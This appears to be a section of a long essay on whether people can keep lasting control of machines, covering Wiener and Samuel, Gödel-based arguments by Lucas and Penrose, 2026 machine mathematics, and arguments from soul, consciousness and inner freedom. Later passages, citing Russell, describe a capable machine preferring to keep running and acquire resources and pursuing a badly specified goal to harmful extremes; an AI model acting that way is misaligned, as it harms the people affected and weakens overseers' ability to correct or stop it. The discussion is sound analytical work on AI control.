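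According to Wiener, the machine could beat the man who had programmed it after 10 to 20 hours of play. He concluded that such machines had definitely escaped from their makers' "completely effective control". Samuel agreed that the program beat him but, Burck reports, said it used no information or technique that people lacked. He said it won only because its memory, accuracy and speed let it finish in seconds an analysis that would take a person years.

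The two accounts are compatible. Samuel had supplied the rules of the game, the list of features and the procedure for changing the weights, so he could say that everything in the program came from him. But he didn't know the final weights until the program found them, and he could not work out in time what the program would do with them, or he would have won. Wiener's argument requires only that Samuel could not predict the program's play in time. Samuel's explanation even supports Wiener, since the argument from speed is about machines that do years of human analysis in seconds.

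The program was weaker than its reputation, though. It became famous in 1962 by beating Robert Nealey, whom IBM presented as one of the foremost players in the United States. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* quotes the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer, who found that Nealey's tournament record did not justify that description. Schaeffer's own checkers program later showed that both sides had made terrible mistakes. Nealey won the rematch with one win and five draws. In 1966 Samuel's program played four games against each of the two contenders for the world championship and lost all eight. Its record is evidence that a machine can outplay its maker, but not that it can outplay everybody. Samuel also did not lose control of the program in any sense that mattered, since he could switch it off at any time and would lose only the game.

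### Derived, but not foreseen

"Nothing comes out which has not been put in" can mean that everything a machine does is caused by its design, its instructions and its inputs. That is true, but it is also true of a bridge that collapses. The phrase can also mean that the makers knew or intended whatever comes out. That would help them keep control, but it is often false. Samuel proves the first claim, but his argument relies on something closer to the second.

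A programmer may determine everything a program will ever do without being able to find out what that is, except by running it. Similarly, anyone who writes down the axioms of arithmetic has in a sense put in every theorem that follows from them, including theorems that nobody will prove for a thousand years.

Even if a machine's intentions all come from its programmer, it doesn't follow that the programmer could correct the program in time. That depends on how fast the machine and the people are. Samuel himself later credited the computer with being a million times faster than the brain. If that advantage carried over fully to a whole task, the machine would do in one second what takes its supervisor more than eleven days. It usually doesn't carry over fully, because fast components don't guarantee fast thinking and because people can make a machine wait for their approval, though each pause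 gives up some of the speed they built it for.

The same is true of a forest fire. A camper who drops a match neither foresees nor intends the path the fire takes. People lose control of fires even though a fire has no will and contains nothing but what the match, the trees and the wind put into it.

Defenders of the argument sometimes compare the computer to a tool. Alongside *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with Wiener, U.S. News & World Report quoted a Dr. Fano, who said that a computer, like a knife, may be dangerous in irresponsible hands, but that nobody would think of banning knives. This is a reasonable point about blame, but it helps less with control, because a careful person can see what a knife is about to do and may not be able to with a computer. Samuel also complained in 1981 that people who followed Wiener were flaying the computer for man's failings. Perhaps they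 were, but people can be entirely to blame for what a machine does and still be unable to stop it.

### Magic or illusion

Samuel ended his argument by saying that anyone who thinks a machine could acquire a will of its own must either believe in magic or believe that man's will is an illusion and his actions are "as mechanical as the machine's".

This leaves out the possibility that human will is both real and mechanical. People make plans, weigh reasons and stick to decisions, and they might do all of it with brains that follow physical laws as strictly as a computer follows its program. If so, a mechanical thing can have a will, and a machine might acquire one without magic. Samuel's dilemma works only if nothing mechanical can have a will. His argument that machines merely carry out their makers' intentions therefore depends on the claim that the human will is not mechanical, for which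 he offers no evidence.

Some of Samuel's colleagues rejected his argument. According to Burck, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon of the Carnegie Institute of Technology argued that people are just as determinate as computers, because their genes program them at birth and their later traits depend on how they absorb experience. On their view, Samuel's reasoning would also apply to people. A daughter's intentions derive from her genes, upbringing and experience, according to rules she did not choose. Yet nobody concludes that her intentions are really her parents', or that her parents will always control her.

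If Samuel was right that the human will is not mechanical, then machines lack something people have, but it doesn't follow that people can control them. Samuel's checkers program had no will, and it beat him. In his paper, Wiener claims that machines can be original and that people may be too slow to correct them. He doesn't claim there that machines have wills, and neither of his claims depends on what the will is.

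### What Samuel kept in 1981

Two decades later, when Samuel was at Stanford, P. R. Masani, a mathematician at the University of Pittsburgh, asked him to comment on a paper from the early 1950s in which Wiener was much less worried about machines. In his covering letter, Samuel (1981) admits that he disagreed with Wiener so much that he found it very difficult to write a satisfactory review.

In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) calls Wiener's later concern with the dangers of automation "almost paranoid" and says that his fears had proved largely unjustified. This was a fair judgment of the computers that existed by 1981, which had done a great deal of good and had not taken over anything. But Wiener had warned about machines operating at a higher and higher level, and twenty years without trouble from much weaker machines could not show whether he was right about those.

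Samuel had also changed his mind about how much computers could do, or at least how soon they could do it. In 1964 he had stressed the wide gap between the machine and the brain. Now he wrote that the gap had greatly narrowed, and that computers were taking over many tasks people had once thought only humans could do. He even criticised Wiener for confusing the difficult with the impossible.

Samuel kept the claim that machines have no will. In the older paper, Wiener wrote that machines were at a much lower level of organisation and complexity than the human organism, and that the dangers they posed were not those of "an independent will". In his draft of 4 March 1981, Samuel wrote that computers had become more complex since then, but that "the conclusion is still valid". If Wiener inferred the lack of a will from the lack of complexity, Samuel kept the conclusion after its main support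 had weakened, and his drafts offer no new support. The drafts also don't repeat the dilemma about magic and illusion, but that may mean little, since Samuel was reviewing a different paper and had no particular reason to bring it up.

### Systems that learn from data

The argument from the maker's intention applies best when a person writes the machine's rules. Burck assumed that someone must write them "in minute and comprehensive detail". But his article quotes Selfridge and the psychologist Ulric Neisser, who observed that people often recognise a pattern without knowing how they do it. If programmers could put into a machine only what they could spell out, no machine could recognise a face.

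Engineers got round this by having machines learn from examples. To build a language model, they choose the general form of the network, collect an enormous amount of text and define a measure of error. An automatic procedure then adjusts billions of numerical weights, a little at a time, to reduce the error. Nobody writes the rules the finished model follows. Samuel's program also adjusted its own weights, but it had few of them, and each belonged to a feature he had chosen. The features inside a language model develop during training, and researchers have to look for them afterwards.

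Samuel's premise is still true of such systems in a limited sense, because the engineers specified the training procedure. But much of what the model does comes from text that millions of people wrote for other purposes, and much of the rest comes from whatever behaviour scored well in training. Its behaviour therefore results from the engineers' choices but doesn't express their intentions in any detail. Yampolskiy complained in 2026 that nobody fully understands today's AI agents, which could not be said of a thermostat. Developers can predict a good deal about how their systems usually behave, but they learn this mainly by testing them, much as Samuel learned how well his program played.

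Samuel saw that large neural networks might be an exception. In his 1960 reply he wrote that their behaviour would be unpredictable and therefore potentially dangerous, and that if they ever became practical, people would have to look at them much more closely than he or Wiener had. He didn't expect this to happen soon. Burck reports that by 1964 Samuel thought building a reasonable copy of the brain was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. Burck adds an estimate that copying all the brain's cells and connections would cost more than $1 quintillion, but his own figures (10 billion cells at five cents each, and a hundred connections per cell at one cent each) come to only about $10 billion.

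Good (1962) took the possibility more seriously. He thought that programming techniques might not be enough, and that machines might need random-looking networks structured somewhat like the brain. Samuel later moved partly toward this view. In *AI, Where It Has Been and Where It Is Going* (1983), he called learning the central problem of AI research and predicted systems that would learn from their own experience as well as from experts.

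Samuel's best reason for expecting people to stay in control was that machines would improve only as fast as people's understanding of thinking, so control would grow along with capability. Evolution already gave some reason to doubt this, since it produced human intelligence without any understanding being involved. Training has weakened the argument further, because engineers can now make a system more capable by adding data and computing power, whether or not they understand it any better.

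LeCun forecasts that people will design superintelligence to be obedient. Nobody would need to do that if machines could only carry out their makers' intentions.

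## Does Gödel's theorem show that the human mind is not a machine?

Samuel offered no evidence that the human will is not mechanical, but the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas thought he could prove that the mind as a whole is not. In *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961), he argued that Gödel's theorem in mathematical logic refutes mechanism, the thesis that some rule-following machine could do everything the human mind does. If he was right, people have a faculty that no machine can have, and somebody might hope to base lasting control of machines on it.

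The theorem comes from the logician Kurt Gödel, who published it in 1931. It is about formal systems.

### Formal systems

A formal system consists of a finite alphabet of symbols, some starting strings called axioms, and rules for turning strings into new ones. Any string that the rules produce from the axioms is a theorem.

In a tiny example, the only axiom is I+I=II. One rule adds a stroke at the front of a string and another at the end. The other adds a stroke just after the plus sign and another at the end. Using the first rule once and the second twice gives II+III=IIIII, which people can read as 2 + 3 = 5.

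Applying the rules doesn't require knowing what the strokes mean, so a computer program can do it and print one theorem after another. Logicians have written much richer systems that cover ordinary arithmetic, with both addition and multiplication. Such a system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Under the usual rules of logic, every statement, including 0 = 1, follows from a single contradiction, so an inconsistent system is useless for telling truth from falsehood.

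One might hope for a consistent system that proves every truth of arithmetic. Gödel showed that there isn't one.

### Gödel's theorem

Gödel's proof turns statements about proofs into statements about numbers. He gave every formula and every sequence of formulas a code number, much as a computer stores text as numbers. Whether a certain sequence proves a certain formula then depends on an arithmetical relation between two numbers, and the system can express that relation. Gödel used this to construct a sentence, G, that amounts to the following:

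*No number is the code number of a proof of G.*

Suppose the system could prove G. The proof would have a code number, and the system could confirm by calculation that this number encodes a proof of G. It would then have proved both G and its negation, so it would be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore can't prove G. Since G is the claim that no such proof exists, G is true.

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem is that every consistent formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic has a Gödel sentence, which is true but which the system can't prove. Stanisław Krajewski points out in the collection *Humans, Machines, and Gödel* (2020) that mathematicians can restate this sentence as the claim that a particular equation has no whole-number solutions.

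Gödel's second theorem follows from the first. The system can reproduce the reasoning above and prove that *if* it is consistent, then G is true. If it could also prove that it is consistent, it could prove G, which the first theorem rules out for a consistent system. So no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

### Lucas's argument

Lucas applied the theorem to minds roughly as follows:

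1. A machine has finitely many parts, and so finitely many built-in assumptions and types of operation. People could write these down as axioms and rules. Everything the machine could ever produce as a truth of arithmetic is therefore a theorem of some formal system.
2. A machine that matched a human mind would have to be able to do arithmetic, and it would have to be consistent.
3. It would therefore have a Gödel sentence, which it could never produce as a truth.
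4. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that this sentence is true.
5. The person can do something the machine can't, so the machine doesn't match the person's mind.

Adding a randomising device to the machine doesn't change the result. Lucas allows the machine to choose at random between permitted steps, such as which theorem to prove next. As long as every permitted step follows the rules, no series of random choices will lead to G.

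Lucas waits for the mechanist (someone who holds that the mind is a machine) to specify a machine, and then finds the sentence that this particular machine can't prove. He doesn't claim that there is one truth that no machine can prove.

### Good's reply

The mechanist could repair the machine by adding the missing sentence as a new axiom. Lucas foresaw this and answered that the repaired machine is a different machine with its own Gödel sentence. Good first replied to Lucas in 1965, the year of his paper on the ultra-intelligent machine. In *Human and Machine Logic* (1967), he took the repair much further, pointing out that a program can carry out the step from a system to its Gödel sentence because the step follows a fixed recipe.

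If ordinary arithmetic, F0, proves only truths, it cannot prove its Gödel sentence, G0. Adding G0 to F0 gives a stronger system, F1, which can prove G0 but not its own Gödel sentence, G1. Adding G1 gives F2, and so on. A program can repeat this forever, printing G0, G1, G2 and the rest without human help.

A program can also print every theorem of every one of these systems. F0 has infinitely many theorems, so the program can't finish F0 before it starts on F1. Instead, it works in rounds. In the first round it prints the first theorem of F0. In the second it prints the second theorem of F0 and the first of F1, and in the third it prints the third of F0, the second of F1 and the first of F2. It eventually prints every theorem. For example, it prints the fifth theorem of F3 in the eighth round, as the 32nd item.

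Logicians call the resulting system Fω, where ω (omega) is the first infinite ordinal, the number that comes after all the whole numbers. Fω contains infinitely many added axioms, but a finite rule generates them, so it is still a formal system. It therefore has a Gödel sentence, Gω, which none of the systems F0, F1, F2 and so on can prove.

| System | How to get it | What it can't prove |
|---|---|---|
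| F0 | ordinary arithmetic | G0 |
| F1 | add G0 to F0 | G1 |
| F2 | add G1 to F1 | G2 |
| Fω | combine F0, F1, F2 and so on | Gω |
| Fω+1 | add Gω to Fω | Gω+1 |
| Fω·2 | combine Fω, Fω+1, Fω+2 and so on | Gω·2 |

The sequence of systems continues through ω·3, ω² and ω to the power ω, and far beyond. Adding one more sentence is always routine, but combining an infinite series of systems is harder, because somebody has to find a finite rule that describes the whole series. No single algorithm can find such a rule at every level.

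Good concluded that anyone who wants to show that minds surpass machines must rely on this "transfinite counting" rather than Gödel's theorem. He believed that a sufficiently well-written program could count as far as any person. Lucas disagreed, saying in his 1996 talk *The Gödelian Argument* that when people run out of names for these infinite numbers, they invent new ones by ingenuity, without following a rule.

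Neither man proved his point. Krajewski cites the computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who thinks that any human being will reach a limit at some point. Listing the names people have invented so far doesn't show that human ingenuity has no limit, because a program could print the same list.

### A match, not a contest

Good called the human's victory over each machine "a hollow one", because a second computer could find the first computer's Gödel sentence too. Lucas's reply, also titled *Human and Machine Logic*, accepts that the second computer could do this. He wrote that if the game is one-upmanship, it must end in a draw, because the person can always outdo any given machine and the mechanist can always produce another machine that does as well.

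But Lucas had proposed a different test. The mechanist claims that a particular machine is equal in intellectual powers to a particular person, and Lucas, who described the mind as "Not effortlessly superior, but incontrovertibly unequal," looks for a difference between them. One difference is enough to refute the claim, even if someone could build another machine that doesn't differ from the person in that way.

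This reply to Good is logically valid. If a person can find a difference between themselves and each machine, then the person isn't any of those machines, even if other machines could find the same differences. But the reply doesn't show that a person can always find a difference.

### Do people know that they are consistent?

The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised the most important objection when Lucas first put the argument to him. By following Gödel's reasoning, a person learns only that *if* the machine is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true. The machine can prove this conditional too. To know something the machine can't prove, the person must also know that the machine is consistent, which may be impossible to establish for anything as complicated as a model of a mind. Even Gottlob Frege, one of the greatest logicians, built a much simpler system that turned out to be inconsistent.

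In *Satan Stultified* (1968), Lucas replied that the mechanist has to vouch for the machine. He would ask the mechanist whether the machine can prove its own Gödel sentence. If the answer is yes, the machine is inconsistent and can't be a serious model of a mind. If the answer is no, the machine is consistent, because an inconsistent machine could prove every sentence. Its Gödel sentence is therefore true, and Lucas knows this.

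But the mechanist may not know the answer. Krajewski shows that no program could even list all the consistent machines. If one could, another program could print the Gödel sentence of each machine on the list. All these sentences are true, so this second program would itself be a consistent machine, and its own Gödel sentence would be among those it prints. But a consistent machine can't print its own Gödel sentence. A mechanist who could always answer Lucas's question would therefore already have an ability that no machine has, which is what Lucas was trying to prove.

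Putnam also suggested that people might be inconsistent machines. Lucas answered that an inconsistent machine would assert anything, whereas people are selective and withdraw their contradictions when they notice them. He compared these contradictions to occasional malfunctions. His answer makes it implausible that people are hopelessly inconsistent, but it can't rule out a contradiction so deep that nobody has found it yet.

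Lucas admitted that he had no formal proof of his own consistency and called his belief in it "an act of faith". The belief is reasonable, since nobody can reason far while doubting all reasoning. But Lucas had set out to refute mechanism with a theorem, and a mechanist can also take it on faith that a machine is consistent.

### Which machine?

Paul Benacerraf (1967), in *God, the Devil, and Gödel*, also asked what a person has to know for Lucas's argument to work. Benacerraf, a philosopher at Princeton, rebuilt the argument line by line and found that three assumptions about a person and a machine can't all be true together:

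- the machine can prove everything the person can prove;
- the person can prove that the machine is able to do ordinary arithmetic;
- the person can prove that everything the machine proves is also within the person's own reach.

Lucas gives up the assumption that the machine can prove everything the person can. But Gödel's theorems only require giving up one of the three assumptions, and it could be either of the others. Perhaps each person is a machine with a program so complicated that the person can't find out which machine they are. Benacerraf wrote that such a person is barred by nature from obeying Socrates' command to know oneself.

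Lucas thought this left mechanism without content, because a mechanist who says that a person is some machine, but never says which, has made no claim that anyone needs to worry about. He added that he wouldn't have to study the program alone, because other mathematicians and computers could help him.

This is a fair complaint about how to conduct a debate, but it doesn't refute Benacerraf. A person could be a machine even if nobody can specify the machine, just as a beach has an exact number of grains of sand even if nobody can ever say what it is.

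A full specification might not help much anyway. The developers of a language model have all its weights, so in principle they could define a formal system for the arithmetical statements the model would assert and compute a Gödel sentence for it. But to know that the sentence was true, they would have to know that the system was consistent, and it probably isn't, given how often language models make mistakes.

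### Gödel and Penrose

Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion than Lucas. In a 1951 lecture, he said that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, or some problems about whole-number equations are absolutely unsolvable. This either-or statement is now known as Gödel's disjunction.

It is less clear what Gödel believed beyond that. Lucas says Gödel plainly rejected the unsolvable problems, which would leave him on Lucas's side. Roman Kossak, the editor of *Humans, Machines, and Gödel*, writes that Gödel believed both halves of the disjunction but couldn't see how to establish either rigorously. In 1972 Gödel told the logician Hao Wang that, as far as anyone had proved, there might be a theorem-proving machine equivalent to human mathematical intuition. He said people might even discover it, but they couldn't prove the equivalence. This is close to Benacerraf's position.

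The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and gave a new version in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* sets out the new version roughly as follows. Suppose a formal system F captures everything a certain mathematician can work out. She knows her reasoning is sound, meaning that it leads only to truths. So she knows that F is sound, and that it stays sound if she adds the statement that she is F. Call the enlarged system F′. She can see that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. But F′ can't prove that sentence, although it is supposed to capture all her reasoning. This is a contradiction, so she isn't F.

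This seems to avoid Putnam's objection, because the mathematician infers F's consistency from her own soundness and doesn't have to inspect F. Critics therefore focus on her claim to know that she is sound. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that this claim by itself leads to a contradiction.

Benacerraf had already derived a contradiction of this kind in 1967. It uses a sentence K, which amounts to the claim that the mathematician can't prove K. If she proved K, K would be false, so if everything she proves is true, she can't prove K. K is therefore true. But by reasoning this way, she has proved K. The argument doesn't assume that she is a machine, so mechanism can't be the source of the contradiction. The most likely source is the assumption that she can prove her own reasoning sound, and Penrose's argument needs a very similar assumption.

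Mathematicians' past mistakes also give them reason for modesty. The computer scientist Drew McDermott pointed out that Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 that four colours are enough for any map, and that nobody found the error in it until 1890. Penrose replied that such mistakes are correctable and that only "unassailable" truths count. McDermott thought Penrose was far too vague about which truths those are.

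Kossak reports that logicians have analysed the arguments of Lucas and Penrose thoroughly and rejected them. That doesn't show that the mind is a machine, because mechanism could be false for reasons unrelated to Gödel's theorem.

### If Lucas were right

But if Lucas's argument is sound, a machine would fall short of people at one intellectual activity, recognising the truth of its own Gödel sentence, and so would not be ultra-intelligent by Good's definition. The argument for an intelligence explosion would then fail at its first premise.

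Even if Lucas's argument were right, it would make almost no difference to control. A machine that surpassed people at strategy, persuasion, engineering and nearly all of mathematics would be just as hard to supervise if it had one blind spot in logic. Lucas himself called the question that machines cannot answer "niggling, even trivial". He granted that machines could outdo human minds in many ways and said he was asking only whether the two are the same.

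Nobody could disable a machine by using its Gödel sentence, which Lucas called its "Achilles' heel". The sentence is a statement about whole numbers, and a machine that can't prove it can still do everything else it was doing. People have similar limits. In 1962 the philosopher C. H. Whiteley offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." Everybody except Lucas can consistently assert it, but that gives them no power over him. Theorems about whether a program can recognise harmful behaviour in another program are more relevant to control.

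Lucas also accepted that people might build a mind. Turing had suggested that machines might change in kind above a certain level of complexity, as a nuclear pile does above its critical size. Lucas replied that this might be so, and that such a thing might get the Gödel question right, but he would then refuse to call it a machine. In his view, people would have created a mind, much as parents do, though out of valves and relays. In 1996 he spoke of "something of silicon with a mind of its own".

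In 1961 Lucas described how people would recognise such a mind. They could no longer fully predict what it would do, it would stop being "entirely docile", and it would do intelligent things that nobody had programmed into it. Good had made docility the condition for keeping an ultra-intelligent machine under control. So by Lucas's own description, the one kind of artefact his argument doesn't cover would be hard to control, whether or not we called it a machine.

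### Machine mathematics in 2026

Some people have thought that Gödel's theorem has practical consequences for mathematics. Krajewski quotes the logician Paul Rosenbloom, who wrote in 1950 that some problems "cannot be solved by machines, that is, brains are indispensable". One might naturally infer that human mathematicians will stay ahead of machines wherever a problem requires insight.

That now looks doubtful. In July 2025, the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematical problems compiled by the research organisation Epoch AI, was about 5%. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version in September 2026.

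Open problems are a harder test, because nobody can compare the result with a known answer. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, most of them produced by an unreleased model, in 372 families of related results. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists some of the most striking claims, including proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem in theoretical computer science, and of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, which is about prime numbers.

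It is too early to say how many of the results are right. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expected some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

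Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field, number theory. He found seven of them relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). A Lean proof can show that a conclusion follows, but not that the result is new or important, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Independent mathematicians had not yet confirmed the collection as a whole.

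Lucas's argument would be unaffected even if every manuscript turned out to be correct. A Lean proof is a derivation in a formal system. If that system is consistent, it has a Gödel sentence that it can't prove, however many other theorems people or machines derive in it. Lucas expected machines to be far better than people at producing many truths of arithmetic. So neither success nor complete failure by machines at mathematics would test his argument.

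The practical reading is different because it is a prediction about what machines will achieve. If the Lean-checked results alone are as new as OpenAI says, a rule-following machine has settled questions that specialists had left open. Defenders of human insight could reply that people still chose the questions. But some mathematicians suspect that the model posed a number of them itself, because they were so specialised or contradicted what experts believed. Infobae reports that OpenAI didn't respond when *Scientific American* asked about this.

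Whether people can follow what a machine has done matters more for control. *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026) reports that a senior mathematician found the manuscript on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. A special human insight into mathematical truth wouldn't help a supervisor much with a proof he can't read. Lean could check the proof for him, but most of what people want machines to do, such as running a company or a power grid, doesn't come with a proof.

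## Is there a human spirit or will that no machine could dominate?

Lucas used mathematics to argue that people have something machines lack. Far more people believe this because they think humans have a soul, conscious desires, or an inner freedom that nobody can take away. Some of them infer that no machine could ever dominate humanity.

A human spirit or will could help people keep control permanently only if it exists, machines can never acquire or overcome it, and it affects the world enough for people to correct or stop a machine in time. Most of the debate is about whether people have such a faculty and whether machines could have it too, with much less about how it would help anyone switch a machine off.

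### The soul

Turing considered a religious version in his 1950 paper and called it the theological objection. According to this objection, thinking is a function of the immortal soul, which God has given to every man and woman but not to animals or machines, so no animal or machine can think.

Turing rejected this argument entirely, but he answered it in theological terms. He thought it put a serious limit on God's power. God could surely give an elephant a soul if he wished, presumably along with a better brain, and could do the same for a machine. Building thinking machines would no more usurp God's power to create souls than having children does. In both cases, people would be providing "mansions for the souls that He creates".

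This reply is only about whether a machine could ever have a soul, not whether souls exist. A believer can answer that God could give a machine a soul but has given no sign of doing so. Neither the theological objection nor the reply is about control, but Turing connected the objection to control when he discussed what he called the "heads in the sand" objection. He wrote that people like to think man is superior to the rest of creation, and would like it best if man were *necessarily* superior, because he could then never lose his "commanding position". Turing thought this feeling helped to explain the popularity of the theological argument. He may have been right, but the argument could still be correct even if people believe it for comfort.

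The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025) gives a much fuller account of the religious view. Two Vatican departments wrote this note on artificial and human intelligence, and Pope Francis approved it. They teach that intellect and free will belong to the soul, which forms a single nature with the body. In their view, human intelligence belongs to the whole person and grows through illness, friendship and other experiences that a machine can't have. They hold that AI can perform tasks but can't think, and that only a human being is a moral agent. Even if a future AI appeared truly intelligent, they write, it would remain "functional in nature".

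The Vatican therefore holds that the faculty exists and that machines will never have it. No test result could contradict this, because the Vatican would count anything a machine did as mere function.

Much like Samuel, the Vatican says that AI systems ultimately pursue goals that humans have assigned to them, but it doesn't conclude that people will stay in charge. It says that as the systems learn more independently, people's ability to keep control of them "may effectively diminish", and that humanity is in some cases already ceding control of the world's resources to machines. It thinks the possible threat to human survival demands serious attention, although it finds misuse by malicious people more pressing. It also warns that people who turn to AI as a substitute for God become enslaved to their own work.

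These warnings are consistent with the doctrine, because something without a soul can still do great harm to people. The bacterium that caused the Black Death killed perhaps a third of the people in Europe. A believer might still hope that God would not let machines rule, but the Vatican doesn't make that argument from providence. It quotes Francis as saying that people are free to use their intelligence for "decadence and mutual destruction".

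On 15 May 2026, Francis's successor, Leo XIV, signed an encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching) about AI. The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) gives its subject as "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence", which suggests that Leo thinks the human person can be harmed.

Others are far more confident. Mind Matters, a website of the Discovery Institute (an American organisation best known for promoting intelligent design), ran a headline dismissing the idea of AI overlords with the words "Ain't Gonna Happen", which comes close to claiming that humans will always keep control. The doctrine of the soul alone can't support that prediction, because the Vatican holds the doctrine and still worries about losing control. The Vatican also calls AI a tool, but this only means that AI isn't a person, and people might still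 be unable to stop it.

### Consciousness and real desire

The American philosopher John Searle made a secular argument of the same shape. In The New York Review of Books of 9 October 2014, he reviewed *Superintelligence*, in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that a superintelligent machine might wipe out humanity. Searle's argument against this runs roughly as follows:

1. A machine that set out by itself to destroy people would need a real motive for doing so.
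2. Only a conscious being can have real motives.
3. Running a program doesn't make a computer conscious.
4. Superintelligent computers "rising up and killing us, all by themselves" are therefore not a real danger.

The third premise comes from the Chinese room, a thought experiment Searle published in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook that tells him which Chinese characters to send out in reply to those that come in. If the rules are good enough, people outside will think someone in the room speaks Chinese. But the man understands none of the Chinese, and Searle argued that a computer running a program understands no more than he does.

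Nearly everyone agrees that people have conscious desires, so the faculty exists, but Searle left open whether machines could have it too. In Scientific American in January 1990, he described humans as machines of a special biological kind and said that someone might be able to build a thinking machine from other materials, such as silicon chips or vacuum tubes. This might turn out to be impossible, he wrote, but "we certainly do not know that yet". He denied only that running a program is enough for thinking. His reassurance therefore covers computers that merely run programs, but not a machine with real desires, which on his view somebody may one day build.

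Several of Searle's critics attack the first premise, arguing that a machine can do harm without a motive in Searle's sense. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2014) made this point in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"*, three weeks before the review's issue date. Searle had written that anyone building an artificial brain must get the inner processes right, and that the outward behaviour doesn't matter otherwise. Hibbard answered that Searle had this backwards when it comes to danger, because the danger lies in what a machine does.

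The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström accepts the Chinese room for the sake of argument in *Does the ‘Chinese room’ argument preclude a robot uprising?* He points out that Searle admitted a program might in principle duplicate all the outward behaviour of a human brain. Such a program would contain something that functions as a desire, which Häggström calls a "z-desire" (the z stands for zombie). Chess programs already have z-desires. A chess program that adjusts its own weights, as Samuel's checkers program did, may start to move both rooks to the same file, although no programmer told it to. It can beat its opponent just as badly with a z-desire to win as with a real one.

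In a reply that MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) reprints, Stuart Russell wrote that the concern is simply a machine's ability to make high-quality decisions in pursuit of a goal that people have specified badly. Such a machine needn't be malicious either, but it will often push anything its goal leaves out to an extreme. If its goal is to minimise a city's energy use, with no mention of warmth, it may turn off the heating in January. Russell added that a sufficiently capable machine will prefer to keep running and to acquire resources, because both help it complete its task.

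Searle's argument works better against the fear, common in films, of a machine that hates people. He also granted that it is easy to imagine a conscious person programming robots to kill every human in sight. Levine, in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, takes the upshot to be that computers endanger people only when other people misuse them. But Russell's machine would freeze the city by accident, without malice or misuse. A passive loss of control, in which people hand decisions over to machines, doesn't require the machines to want anything either.

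Searle comes closer than the Vatican to saying that humans will always keep control, because he rules out a deliberate takeover by computers, but he doesn't claim that people will always be able to correct or stop them. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whom MIRI criticises alongside Searle, made a more limited claim. He wrote that with spectacular luck, AI might have the intentionality of a lizard within thirty years, and that robots using it would be useful tools. His claim depends on slow progress and would no longer hold if progress were fast.

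### The prisoner's freedom

The argument from inner freedom is much older than computers. In his *Discourses*, Epictetus, a Stoic philosopher born a slave in the first century, imagines a tyrant threatening to put him in chains. He answers that the tyrant can chain his leg, but that not even Zeus can overcome his power of choice. When the tyrant threatens to behead him, he replies that he never claimed his neck could not be cut.

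Viktor Frankl, a Viennese psychiatrist who survived Auschwitz and other Nazi camps, reached a similar view. In *Man's Search for Meaning* (1946), he wrote that a person can lose everything except "the last of the human freedoms", the freedom to choose one's attitude to whatever happens. He remembered men who walked through the huts comforting others and giving away their last piece of bread. He admitted there were few of them but thought they proved his claim.

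This idea also has a religious form. The Vatican teaches that people transcend the material universe through their interior life, where they decide their own destiny in the sight of God.

Frankl's examples show that people can respond very differently to the same treatment. They don't show that this freedom is indestructible, and advanced dementia seems able to destroy it. Nor do they show that it has no physical causes, which is the issue behind Samuel's dilemma about the will. But the argument has one advantage over those from the soul and consciousness, because it doesn't require the oppressor to lack anything the victim has. Epictetus's tyrant, for example, also has a power of choice.

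Suppose a woman is in prison for her politics. The warden decides when she eats, when the lights go out and whether her letters leave the building. She chooses not to hate the guards, composes poems in her head and refuses to name her friends. Her inner freedom is real, and it matters outside her cell because it keeps her friends out of prison.

But she has no control over the prison. She can't set its rules, and she can't correct or stop the guards when she notices them breaking those rules. Even if every prisoner were as inwardly free as she is, the doors would still be locked. All of this would still be true if an ultra-intelligent machine replaced the warden.

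Frankl thought that attitude could affect survival. He described a fellow prisoner who dreamed that the war would end for him on 30 March 1945. Liberation didn't come, and the man died on 31 March. But Frankl also wrote that the best of the prisoners did not return. Hope may have given some prisoners a little influence over whether they survived, but it gave them no control over the camp.

Neither man claimed that people will always control what happens to them. Epictetus denied this, listing the body, property, reputation and public office among the things that are not up to us. Anyone who uses him to argue for lasting control has to add a premise he rejected.

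### Does domination need consent?

The best argument for that step is that nobody can dominate people without their consent. The French writer Étienne de La Boétie made this argument in his sixteenth-century *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*. A tyrant has only two eyes and two hands, he wrote, and his subjects lend him the other eyes that spy on them and the other hands that beat them. If they simply stopped serving him, he would fall like a statue without its base. On this view, inner freedom becomes outward power once enough people, including the tyrant's own guards, refuse together.

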